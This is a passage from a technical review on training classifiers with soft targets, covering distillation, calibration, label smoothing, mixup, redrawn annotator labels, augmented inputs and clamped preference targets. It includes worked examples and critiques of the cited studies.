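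Cross-fitting stops a teacher from repeating an input's own label, but the teacher can still be overconfident. Suppose it copies the label of the nearest training input. For a held-out input near x = 0.2, where the true probability of the second class is 0.60, it assigns that class probability 1 in 60% of cases and probability 0 in the rest. Averaging several teachers reduces this overconfidence. If ten of them copy labels from separate datasets, their average has a standard error of 0.15 around the true 0.60, the same as the average of ten annotators' labels. Real ensembles usually share one dataset, so their members make similar mistakes and averaging helps less.

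An ensemble can also stand in for a panel of experts. For severely degraded images, imaging researchers have trained some networks on an ensemble's averaged outputs and others on one-hot labels. The argument for soft targets is strong there because much of the error is irreducible. However, an ensemble's uncertainty may not resemble an expert's, since its networks may all rely on the same accidental correlation in a small set of degraded images, which an expert would probably ignore.

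Stopping the teacher's training early takes less compute. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* found that the predictions for difficult training inputs often move towards the true probabilities before reaching the one-hot label. The paper therefore averages each input's predictions over the course of training. That seems better than picking one epoch for the whole dataset, since clear and ambiguous inputs reach their best predictions at different times.

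All of these remedies are for teachers that fit too closely. A teacher can also fit too loosely, and Dao and colleagues correct for that with the labels. Their student learns log-probabilities by squared error, and the corrected target for each class is

ln p̂ + γ · (y − p̂)

where p̂ is the teacher's probability, y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the strength. Suppose the teacher says 0.50 for the second class at x = 0.2. With γ = 1/p̂ = 2, the corrected targets average −0.693 + 2 × 0.10 = −0.493 over many labels, or a probability of 0.61, close to the true 0.60. The trouble comes with small probabilities. If the teacher gives a class 0.01 and the label happens to be that class, the correction adds 99 to the target. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a smaller γ for each input. On CIFAR-10 intermediate strengths worked best, and accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain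 point. On a census dataset with shallow trees as teachers, the corrected student did better than its teacher.

### Lower variance against the teacher's bias

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) gave the standard explanation of these gains in *Why distillation helps: a statistical perspective*. A classifier's true average loss depends on the true class probabilities. Write ℓ_k = −ln q_k for the loss when the label is k. An example with a one-hot label contributes ℓ_y, for whichever label y happened to come up. An example with an exact soft target contributes Σ p_k ℓ_k. Both are right on average, but they vary by different amounts:

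Var(ℓ_y) = Var(Σ p_k ℓ_k) + E[Var(ℓ_y | x)]

The last term comes from randomness in the sampled label, and exact soft targets remove it. For a prediction of (0.10, 0.90) at x = 0.2, the one-hot loss is 0.105 in 60% of cases and 2.303 in the rest, for an average of 0.984 and a standard deviation of 1.08. The loss with the exact soft target is always 0.984.

A real teacher's probabilities differ from the true ones, which biases the estimated loss. The expected squared error of that estimate is its variance plus the square of the bias. The variance shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the bias does not. The bias is small when the teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones.

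A small calculation shows how the two trade off. Take N inputs close together, each with true probability p of the second class. The share of "second class" labels among them has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. A teacher whose estimate is off by b for all of them has a squared error of b². The teacher is therefore worth p(1 − p)/b² labels:

| x | Worth of a teacher that is off by 0.10 | Worth of a teacher that is off by 0.05 |
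|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 labels | 96 labels |
| 1 | 10 labels | 42 labels |
| 2 | 1.8 labels | 7 labels |
| 3 | 0.2 labels | 1 label |

An imperfect teacher helps a lot on ambiguous inputs and very little on clear ones. The same calculation gives the best mixing weight, λ = w/(w + N), where w is the number of labels the teacher's prediction is worth and N is the number of labels nearby. At x = 0.2, with a teacher error of 0.10, λ should be 0.71 with ten labels nearby and 0.19 with a hundred. Most people tune one λ for the whole dataset, which has to be a compromise between ambiguous and clear inputs.

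Menon and colleagues' account also explains why a more accurate teacher can teach worse. Accuracy depends only on which class the teacher ranks first, but the student's targets include all the probabilities. In the two-class task, a teacher that puts 0.99 on the likelier class at every input has the best possible accuracy, 84.1%. A teacher with nearly the right probabilities but its boundary at x = 0.2 instead of 0 has an accuracy of 83.6%. The first teacher's average loss on new labels is 0.74, worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. The second teacher's loss is 0.37, close to the minimum of 0.36, so it is the better teacher despite its lower accuracy.

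A less accurate teacher can train better students. When Morad and colleagues converted trained teachers into approximately Bayesian ones, the teachers' accuracy fell by about half a point each time, but the students improved in 11 of 12 pairs. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, report the reverse for label smoothing, which made a teacher more accurate and its students slightly worse at all three temperatures they tried.

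Zhou and colleagues also show that the trade-off varies across training examples. They split the gradient on the labelled class's logit into two parts, one from the label and one from the difference between the teacher's target and the label. They call an example a "regularization sample" when the second part is larger. At temperature 1, this happens exactly when the student is more confident in the label than the teacher is. On CIFAR-100, between 15,000 and 25,000 of the 50,000 training examples were regularization samples. At each temperature, the teacher with more of these samples produced the worse student. But removing them from distillation also made results worse, so Zhou and colleagues gave them a lower weight instead.

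That is sensible for accuracy but risky for calibration. When the student becomes more confident than the teacher on an ambiguous input, the soft target helps by pulling the prediction back. Zheng and Yang do nearly the opposite, multiplying each example's distillation loss by the sum of the teacher's probabilities, each raised to the power 1/T. This weight is 1 for a one-hot output and grows as the output gets flatter. For the cat picture at T = 2, it is 1.68. Giving flatter outputs more weight follows from the calculation above, as long as the flatness reflects a truly ambiguous input and not a poorly trained teacher.

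### Why exact probabilities steady the training

Menon and colleagues' argument concerns the loss. Morad and colleagues carry it over to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights after each small batch. With one-hot labels, standard theory bounds the expected squared distance between the weights after t steps and the best weights θ* by

(1 − αμ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + (2α/μ) · σ

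where θ₀ holds the starting weights, α is the learning rate, μ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum, and σ is the average squared gradient that remains at θ*. The first term fades with training. The second is a floor. With one-hot labels it never vanishes, because their gradient noise persists even at the best model. A lower learning rate lowers the floor but slows the training.

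With the true class probabilities as targets, the gradient on every example is zero at the best model, so σ is zero and the floor disappears. Morad and colleagues prove this and also prove that the permitted learning rate doubles. Their proofs assume that the student can represent the true probabilities and that the loss has a fairly simple shape, which a deep network's loss doesn't have. The conclusion is still plausible near the end of training.

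A noisy teacher brings the floor back, so it beats one-hot labels only while the noise is small. Morad and colleagues model the teacher's output as the true probabilities plus random errors that average zero. With two classes, if the noisy probabilities still add up to 1, the variance of the teacher's probability must be below p(1 − p), the variance of a one-hot label, where p is the true probability of either class. The teacher's standard deviation must therefore stay below about 0.49 at x = 0.2 and about 0.05 at x = 3.

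They tested the theory on synthetic data from five classes. Each class was a Gaussian in 30 dimensions with variance 2.5, centred on a point whose coordinates they drew at random from −1, 0 and 1. Two centres are typically four standard deviations apart, so the Bayes error is about 2% for two classes and at most 9% for all five. They trained small networks on half of the 50,000 examples for 45,000 steps each, using one-hot labels, exact probabilities from Bayes' rule, or noisy versions of those probabilities as targets.

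All the networks approached the minimum loss at the same speed. The network trained on exact probabilities then settled smoothly at the minimum, while the others kept fluctuating above it, and fluctuated more when their targets were noisier. Accuracy was highest with exact probabilities and fell as the targets got noisier. In a further experiment, repeated 15 times at each noise level, both the average results and the size of the fluctuations fitted the predicted curve.

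The experiment confirms the floor, but it could not have tested the threshold, because every noisy teacher was better than one-hot labels by construction. Morad and colleagues drew the noisy targets from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter ε sets how close the draws stay to the truth. As ε approaches zero, the draws become random one-hot labels. By their formula, the noise is 1/(1 + ε) times the value for one-hot labels, which is 17% and 67% at the two settings they used, ε = 5 and ε = 0.5. They do find that the best λ depends on the noise. A teacher of this kind is worth 1 + ε labels, so the counting rule would put λ near 0.86 for the better teacher and 0.60 for the worse one.

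Real teachers also make errors that do not average to zero. A network that confuses two breeds of dog does so on many similar pictures, and the student learns the confusion as if the pictures were ambiguous. Morad and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of bias.

### Bayesian teachers on CIFAR-100

Their practical advice is to use a Bayesian neural network as the teacher. Such a network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Every run draws a new set of weights, and the teacher's output is the average over ten runs, so it works much like an ensemble. They compared Bayesian and ordinary teachers on 12 pairs of image classifiers, with five repeated runs and six combinations of λ and the two temperatures per pair. They report the best of the six. These are the accuracies for half of the pairs:

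| Teacher → student | Student without a teacher | With an ordinary teacher | With a Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 73.23% | 75.92% | 76.92% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 73.23% | 76.26% | 77.27% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 73.52% | 76.08% | 77.61% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 67.70% | 70.80% | 72.94% |
| VGG-13 → WRN-40-1 | 65.03% | 67.90% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-50 → WRN-16-2 | 67.70% | 69.36% | 73.63% |

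The 4.27-point gain that Morad and colleagues highlight, in the last row, compares two kinds of teacher. The comparison with the first column matters more for deciding whether to give up one-hot labels. Distilled students scored higher than students without a teacher in all 12 pairs, by 1.7 to 3.9 points with ordinary teachers and 3.7 to 6.3 with Bayesian ones. Choosing the best of six settings favors the distilled students, since those without a teacher had only one. But repeated runs of the same setting typically differ by about 0.3 points, so this can explain only a small part of the gain.

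Much of the difference between the two kinds of teacher is in how much they depend on temperature. At temperature 1, Bayesian teachers improved their students by 1.9 to 3.7 points over training without a teacher, while ordinary teachers gave almost no improvement. For the second pair in the table, changing the temperatures moved the student's accuracy by 3.3 points with an ordinary teacher and 1.1 with a Bayesian one. Using a Bayesian teacher therefore reduces the need to search for the right temperature.

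Morad and colleagues attribute this to better calibration. That is probably right, but their experiments measure accuracy and its fluctuations, not how close the teachers' probabilities are to the truth. They also don't directly test ambiguous images.

In a side experiment, they varied how many runs of the Bayesian teacher went into each target. Going from one run to several made the teacher up to about 6 points more accurate, but the student gained 0.4 points in one pair and nothing in the other. The teacher draws new weights for each run, so the student gets a slightly different target in every epoch and averages them itself. This fits the earlier finding that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's network did better when its one-hot labels were redrawn every epoch.

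The quality of the targets mattered more when the student had little data. With 5% of the training images, a VGG-8 student reached 41.6% accuracy with an ordinary VGG-13 teacher and 52.5% with a Bayesian one. With half of the images, the difference was 3 percentage points. Both teachers had trained on the full dataset, so the experiment tested how well they passed on knowledge from the extra images rather than whether soft targets get more out of the same data.

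### Better models or faster training?

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation makes training faster but does not produce a better model. They analyse generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The teacher has all the input features, and the student has only some.

Their first result is that the student learns the same weights from either kind of target. On a fixed dataset, this happens because fitting the teacher by maximum likelihood makes its errors, the predictions minus the labels, sum to zero when weighted by any of its features. The student's features are among the teacher's, so replacing the labels with the teacher's predictions leaves the equations for the student's best weights unchanged.

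The second result concerns speed. The noise in the student's gradients depends on the squared gap between its prediction and the target. With one-hot labels, this gap comes from the randomness of the label and from the features the student lacks. Distillation removes the first source, which reduces the noise by at least the average of Var(y | x)·vvᵀ, where v holds the student's features. Suppose the true probability is 0.60 and the student, lacking some feature, predicts 0.50. The average squared gap is 0.25 with one-hot labels and 0.01 with the teacher's probability. If the true probability is 0.998 and the student predicts 0.90, the gaps are 0.012 and 0.010. The advantage grows with label variance, so it comes almost entirely from ambiguous inputs.

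Xie and colleagues' experiments support this. In simulated logistic regression, distillation's advantage grew with the variance of the labels. On Fashion-MNIST, distilled students came close to the final weights in fewer steps, even at the best step size for one-hot labels. Xie and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 language model on web text grouped by how unpredictable each next word was. Distillation reduced the number of steps needed to reach the same loss in every group, and the reduction was largest for the least predictable text.

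*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training only up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. If someone has to train the teacher first and needs just one student, ordinary training is generally the better use of computation. Xie and colleagues interpret this work as showing that, given enough data, even the best choice of teacher does not produce a better student than the labels do.

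This is compatible with the gains of several points on CIFAR-100 because the studies covered different situations. Xie and colleagues' theorem for fixed datasets covers models with a single well-defined best fit, which a large image classifier that memorises one-hot labels does not have. Morad and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, and their students without a teacher would be unlikely to catch up with more training, because the teacher changes the solution that a memorising network reaches.

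When every step uses a fresh example, as in the pre-training of large language models, learning faster and ending up with a better model are partly the same thing. A student that needs half as many steps also needs half as much data, so with the same data it is the better model. But in Xie and colleagues' analysis of that case, the teacher already has the best possible weights, which amounts to having seen unlimited data. Their fixed-dataset result is a more useful warning, because there a teacher fitted to the same examples, by a method that doesn't memorise, does not improve the student's final solution.

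Distillation should therefore help most with small datasets, ambiguous inputs and networks that can memorise, or when the teacher has learned from more data than the student will get.

### Clamped preference targets

Language models now also act as teachers for preferences, where their targets are often far too confident. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic asked a language model which of two responses was less harmful and trained a preference model on the probability it gave each option. These soft targets worked much better than targets of 0 and 1, and the researchers thought this was because the probabilities were well calibrated.

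That changed when they had the feedback model reason step by step before answering. The model usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, so the probability of its final answer was close to 0 or 1. The researchers then clamped the targets. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60%, the range they used, helped more. Without clamping, the assistant they trained with these preferences gave more extreme responses.

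Like the graded target for "slightly better", a clamped target keeps the gap between two scores small. This limits overconfidence, but it gives a narrow preference of 0.65 and a near-certain 0.99 the same target. For any answer outside the range, clamping is a strong form of label smoothing, equivalent to taking the one-hot label and spreading 80% of its probability evenly over both options. The bounds of 40 and 60 were chosen by trial and error, without estimating how often people would disagree.

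Later work tried to improve the probabilities themselves. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google presented each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the two results. They trained the reward model on the averaged probabilities and described this as a form of distillation. If a feedback model gives the first response 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the average is 0.6. This equals the clamp's upper limit, but here it comes from the teacher's inconsistent answers, and a pair that gets 0.9 in both orders keeps a target of 0.9.

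## Training on soft targets

The default way to train on soft targets is to store one for each input and minimise its cross-entropy with the network's prediction. This is hard to improve on when the targets are good. But with only a few votes per input, a network may learn better from one-hot labels redrawn from those votes. A stored target can also no longer match the input after training crops or distorts it.

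### Forward and reverse KL

Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), while some distillation methods minimise the reverse, KL(q‖p). As *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) notes, the choice matters only when something keeps the student from matching the target.

If the target is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the student can only put all its probability on one class, the reverse divergence is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for the first class, 1.20 for the second and 2.30 for the third. Minimizing it therefore selects the first class, with no added penalty for ignoring the others. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the same result for any distribution made of separate clusters. The forward divergence is infinite for all three choices, because each gives zero probability to classes that the target includes.

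A softmax can represent any distribution for a single input, so real classifiers are limited in a different way: they can't treat every input separately. Suppose a student has to give the same prediction for two inputs, one with the target above and one that is almost clear. The forward divergence is lowest at the ordinary average of the two targets, and the reverse divergence at their geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1:

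| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the ambiguous input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Target of the clear input | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Best shared prediction, forward KL | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Best shared prediction, reverse KL | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The first class is right 80% of the time over these two inputs, so a model trained with the reverse divergence is badly overconfident. The reverse divergence also fails on many vote shares, because if no annotator chose a class, its target is zero and the divergence is infinite for any softmax output.

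The entropy column follows a general rule. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that when a softmax network has reached a local optimum of the forward divergence, its predictions on the training inputs satisfy

average entropy of predictions = average entropy of targets + average KL divergence

At an optimum, scaling all the logits up or down slightly cannot improve the loss, so the average entropy of the predictions equals the average entropy of the targets plus the average KL divergence from the targets to the predictions. In the example, 0.62 = 0.46 + 0.16. One-hot targets have no entropy, so the average entropy of the predictions equals the training loss, and a network that has memorised its labels puts all its probability on one class for every training input. With soft targets, the average entropy of the predictions cannot end up below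 that of the targets. Reverse KL does not guarantee this. In a small simulated language model, it usually left the student with less entropy than the teacher, but with more when the task was far too hard for the student.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* directly compares forward and reverse KL on language models. A student with 546 million parameters, distilled from a teacher with 1.82 billion, had a loss on real text of 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The test somewhat favours forward KL, because the loss on real text is itself a forward measure, but it's the right test for anyone who wants accurate probabilities.

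### A fresh label every epoch

Another way to train on a soft target is to draw a new one-hot label from it every epoch and use that label in the loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared this with putting the annotator distribution directly in the loss, using the same network and CIFAR-10H images as in their test of labels held fixed.

They redrew labels in two ways, neither of which makes the epochs longer. The first draws a random label for each image at the start of each epoch. The second cycles through the actual votes, so if three annotators chose "cat" and two chose "dog", the network gets those five labels in a shuffled order over five epochs and then starts again.

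Over ten runs with the full annotator distributions, using the distribution as the target in the loss and training on labels drawn at random from it performed about equally well. Accuracy was 86.9% with soft targets and 87.0% with redrawn labels, and the expected calibration error was 0.019 for both. Cross-entropy against the annotator distributions of the test images was 0.510 with soft targets and 0.505 with redrawn labels, but much worse with majority-vote labels, at 0.728. In a separate set of five runs, cycling through the votes did about as well as random draws.

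To imitate datasets with fewer annotators, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from its annotator distribution and trained on those alone. They still tested against the full distributions. The table gives the average cross-entropy over five runs:

| Votes per image | Vote shares in the loss | Random label each epoch | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
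| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Redrawn labels did better in every row, plausibly because vote shares from a few people are partly luck. If an image that people would split 60–40 on happens to get a 4–1 vote, a network trained on 0.8 and 0.2 every epoch can fit those numbers exactly. Labels that keep changing make the unrepresentative vote harder to memorise. The gain was somewhat larger for images whose sampled votes lay further from the full distribution, but the correlation was weak, between 0.05 and 0.16. Redrawn labels also led to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In the ten-run comparison, the largest curvature of the loss was 105 with redrawn labels and 242 with soft targets. Cycling produces equally flat solutions without any random draws, so the important factor seems to be that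 the label changes.

Five runs are too few to settle this. The study uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on paired runs, and with five pairs the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32 = 0.031, which requires one method to win all five. That happened in 9 of the 12 comparisons, which cover random draws and two vote orders at four vote counts. A standard correction for twelve comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12 = 0.004, which would have taken at least eight runs. The comparisons also overlap, because the three methods at each vote count are compared with the same soft-target runs. If those runs happened to be unusually poor, all three methods would look better than they are.

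The table shows a sign of such bad luck. Soft targets did worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should not make them worse. With 50 votes, they also did much worse than the 0.510 from the full distributions, which rest on only about 51 votes per image. The effect of random variation, or of some difference between the two sets of runs, seems nearly as large as the gain from redrawing.

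Across ten runs, soft targets and redrawn labels did not differ significantly (p-values between 0.38 and 0.92), but accuracy varied by about one point from run to run, so the study could easily have missed a gap of half a point. The cross-entropy gap to majority voting is clearer, at more than five times the run-to-run variation.

The test with fixed labels showed that labels have to change often. They also have to come from the right image. One control randomly swapped whole annotator distributions between images before training. Accuracy fell to 12%, and the cross-entropy was 2.30, the same as giving all ten classes equal probability. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh conclude that each image needs its own distribution. This is likely, but the control doesn't establish it, because the swap also gives most images the wrong top class, which would make any training method fail. A better control would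 swap distributions only between images with the same majority label. The network would still learn the classes, and any loss in quality would come from misplaced ambiguity.

In practice, the choice matters little when each input has dozens of votes. With five or ten, redrawing costs nothing and is worth trying.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Soft targets may help only because they are soft. Label smoothing and mixup are a good test of this because they soften labels without any information about how ambiguous an input is.

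In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) write the smoothed target as (1 − α)·y + α/K, where y is the one-hot label, α the amount of smoothing and K the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the labelled class gets a target of 0.91. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and sets the target to the proportions of the blend, as *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (2018) describes. An image made of 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph gets 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", regardless of what a person would see in it.

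Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran both on the same CIFAR-10H images. The last column is the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' votes. It is high if the network is unsure about the same images as people are.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error | Cross-entropy against annotators | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 | 0.29 |
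| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 | 0.25 |
| Annotator distributions | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 | 0.39 |

Label smoothing gave a little under half of the cross-entropy improvement that annotator distributions gave, and about a fifth of the calibration improvement. It made the network less confident, but on the wrong images, so the entropy correlation fell below that of majority voting.

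Mixup had the best accuracy, probably because 8,000 images is a small set and blending creates more, but it also had the worst calibration error. Its squared error against the votes was slightly lower than that of annotator distributions (0.150 versus 0.155), though the difference is well within the variation between runs. For someone who needs only the predicted class, mixup is worth considering before paying for more annotators.

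The claim that softness does most of the work comes from language inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a well-calibrated model already captures human disagreement, so nobody needs to collect it. They trained BERT, a language model, on SNLI and MNLI and then fine-tuned it on about 36,000 further pairs with roughly five labels each. They used one-hot, smoothed or annotator targets, and tested the results against ChaosNLI's 100 labels per pair. The scores are Jensen–Shannon distances, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, and lower is better:

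| Fine-tuning targets | ChaosNLI pairs from SNLI | ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 0.343 |
| One-hot labels | 0.261 | 0.348 |
| Smoothed, 0.9 on the label | 0.251 | 0.319 |
| Smoothed, 0.8 on the label | 0.233 | 0.264 |
| Smoothed, 0.6 on the label | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Annotator distributions | 0.192 | 0.276 |

Training on annotator distributions works clearly better than label smoothing on the SNLI pairs, while smoothing works better by a smaller margin on the MNLI pairs. The fine-tuned models had almost the same accuracy throughout. The evidence given for the claim therefore supports at most half of it, and the comparison favors smoothing in two ways.

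The best smoothing value differs between the two test sets. Wang and colleagues set it a little above the model's accuracy, at 0.8 for SNLI and 0.6 for MNLI, which requires knowing how accurate the model will be on the test data. A more typical 0.9 does worse than annotator distributions on both. Their temperature scaling results have the same problem. A temperature picked on the test set, which they say they did for illustration, lowers the MNLI distance to 0.233, but the temperatures they picked on separate data gave 0.227 for SNLI and 0.290 for MNLI, both worse than annotator distributions.

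Second, ChaosNLI contains only disputed pairs. On the MNLI half, the model was 86% confident on average before fine-tuning and 56% accurate. Lowering its confidence everywhere works well if every test input is ambiguous but poorly on ordinary data, as Wang and colleagues found. When they searched for the best smoothing separately by how confident the model was, the best weight on the label ranged from 0.6 for the least confident predictions to 1.0, which is no smoothing, for the most confident. The right softness depends on the input, and annotator distributions provide a different softness for each one.

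*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) makes a similar argument about distilling language models. The teacher helped most on words that are hard to predict, while label smoothing should help most on easy ones. The paper's claim that this "definitively refutes" the idea that distillation is a form of smoothing is too strong, because the effect of smoothing was derived from a formula rather than measured. The direction of the difference agrees with the CIFAR-10H results.

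### What smoothing erases

Label smoothing improves calibration on ordinary test sets. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.150 with one-hot labels and 0.024 with smoothing, about the same as with temperature scaling. The drawbacks of label smoothing appear when someone uses the probabilities for other purposes.

Label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher, even when it lowers the network's own test error. On MNIST, a teacher trained with one-hot labels had 0.67% test error and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had 0.59%, but its student had 0.91%. The smoothed target is the same for all images of a class, so training pushes the network to place every cat, for example, equally far from "dog", "truck" and every other class. Its representations of each class's training images collapse into a tight cluster, and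 the network loses the information that a particular cat looks like a dog. Müller and colleagues measured this on two classes by estimating how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image produced it. Late in training, the estimate for the smoothed network fell to little more than one bit, which is just enough to tell the two classes apart.

Later work disputes how much this matters. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) finds that students of smoothed teachers do about as well as other students on validation data, or better. In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) attribute the conflicting findings to differences in distillation temperature. Smoothing has the useful side effect of moving similar classes, such as two breeds of poodle, further apart,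 and at a temperature of 1 the student inherits this separation. At higher temperatures, the student's representations of one class drift towards similar classes, and the benefit is lost. They therefore recommend smoothed teachers at temperature 1.

That advice is wrong for ambiguous inputs, though it may be good for accuracy, which is what this dispute is about. Both later papers accept that label smoothing erases information about how an image resembles other classes, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues add that a higher temperature can't bring it back. A teacher meant to supply that information should be trained without label smoothing.

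The probabilities can also be used to decide when to abstain. In selective classification, the system rejects inputs on which its highest class probability is too low, for example to pass them to a doctor. Only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters here, and wrong predictions should rank below right ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained ImageNet classifiers and models that label each pixel of a street scene, changing only the amount of label smoothing. More smoothing made the rankings worse. When they allowed at most 1% error among accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed models had to reject almost every image.

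Their explanation uses the gradient of the loss. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds this term to the gradient on the largest logit:

α · (P(correct) − 1/K)

P(correct) is the true probability that the predicted class is right. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, smoothing pushes the predicted class's logit down with a force of 0.09 when P(correct) is 0.9, but only 0.03 when it is 0.3. Because the network fits some inputs better than others, two predictions can have the same confidence but different values of P(correct). Smoothing then lowers confidence more for the prediction that is more likely to be right.

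The effect is strongest on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted only the most confident tenth of predictions. The error rate among these was 1.8% with ordinary training, 5.2% with α = 0.1 and 10.0% with α = 0.3. Most of the extra mistakes were on sketches.

Dividing each input's logits by their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score restored most of the lost ranking. This did little for networks trained on one-hot labels, since it works by undoing the uneven push. The study included no networks trained on annotator distributions. Such targets should not cause the same damage, because they lower confidence most on inputs where people disagree, which a good system would reject first.

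### Targets for cropped and noisy inputs

Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops, flips or recolours each image every epoch and normally keeps its label. A small crop of a cat photograph may contain only grass, but the target still assigns 100% probability to "cat".

Suppose the training code for the two-class task adds normal noise with standard deviation 1 to each x and keeps the stored soft target. An input at x = 2 might move to x = 0.2 but still have a target of 0.98. With unlimited data, the mismatched targets average to the probabilities of the noisier task, in which the log-odds at any point are x instead of 2x. The trained classifier then predicts 0.73 for a clean test input at x = 1, where the true probability is 0.88. If the training code instead recomputes each target by putting the shifted x into the original formula, every target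 is correct for a clean input at that position. The noise then only adds more points at which to learn the correct function, and the classifier predicts 0.88 at x = 1.

A teacher network can replace the formula, since it can predict on each crop. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested whether this is worth the computation, using a very large ResNet-152 as the teacher and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the student. They compared targets stored once per image, including an average over 1,000 crops, with targets the teacher computes on the same crop the student receives.

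When students trained for 10,000 epochs on 1,020 flower photographs, those with stored targets memorised them, reaching a much lower training loss but also a lower accuracy. Students with recomputed targets kept improving, including those that also trained on mixup blends, where the target was the teacher's prediction for the blend instead of the mixing proportions. Similarly, on ImageNet, students with stored targets began to overfit after about 600 epochs, while a student with recomputed targets and mixup reached 82.3% accuracy after 9,600 epochs, close to the teacher's 83.0%. Students also did worse when they and the teacher were given different random crops of the same image than when they were given the same crop.

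This is strong evidence about accuracy, but Beyer and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their training schedules are far longer than most people can run. Calibration probably suffers too, because memorising a stored soft target is a milder form of the same failure as memorising a one-hot label.

Storing several targets per image is a compromise, and a few are not enough. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) shows that the teacher's predictions vary so much between crops that the average of a small sample can favour the wrong class. *LAVA* (2022) gives the example of a picture with several objects, where a crop can move the focus from one to another.

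The quality of recomputed targets depends on how well the teacher judges distorted images. *Cross-View Consistency Regularisation for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) warns that some heavily distorted images are almost unrecognisable and that the teacher's predictions on them can mislead the student. Its method keeps only the teacher's confident predictions. This filter works poorly for ambiguous inputs because it discards predictions that correctly reflect the ambiguity along with the misleading ones, so milder distortions are safer.

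Annotator distributions pose a harder problem, since nobody is going to ask fifty people about every crop. One answer is a rule that softens the target by how much of the image is left. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, base theirs on experiments in which people recognised half-hidden objects well and then failed rapidly as more disappeared:

target for the label = 1 − (1 − 1/K)·(1 − v)²

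Here v is the fraction of the image that is visible. With 100 classes, the labeled class gets a probability of 0.95 when 77% of the image is visible, 0.75 when half is, 0.44 when a quarter is, and 0.01, which is chance level, when none is. The other classes share the remaining probability equally.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times per method. The error was 20.8% with ordinary small crops, and much larger crops with unchanged one-hot labels raised it by 2.2 points. The best version of the rule, which also gives heavily cropped images less weight in the loss, had an error of 18.3%, compared with 19.5% for label smoothing and 19.9% for mixup. Combined with other distortions, the method also cut the calibration error by more than half.

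The rule assumes that the full image has one certain label and that all images lose information at the same rate. Neither assumption holds for a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog. An obvious extension is to soften the annotator distribution in the same way, but none of the experiments above tried this. If annotators split 60–40 between two classes and the image lost half its area, the targets for those classes would become about 0.45 and 0.30, with the rest spread over other classes. Keeping the stored distribution is probably harmless with the small shifts and flips that are standard for CIFAR images, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's good results with soft targets all come from training that kept it.

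## Measuring calibration on ambiguous inputs

When annotators split 60–40 on an image, a classifier trained on soft targets should have a confidence of about 0.6. Expected calibration error (ECE) penalizes this when the test labels are majority votes, so soft-target training needs a different calibration measure. A better measure also shows whether it is enough to train on one-hot labels and correct the confidence afterwards, which takes much less work.

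### Why a perfect classifier fails the usual test

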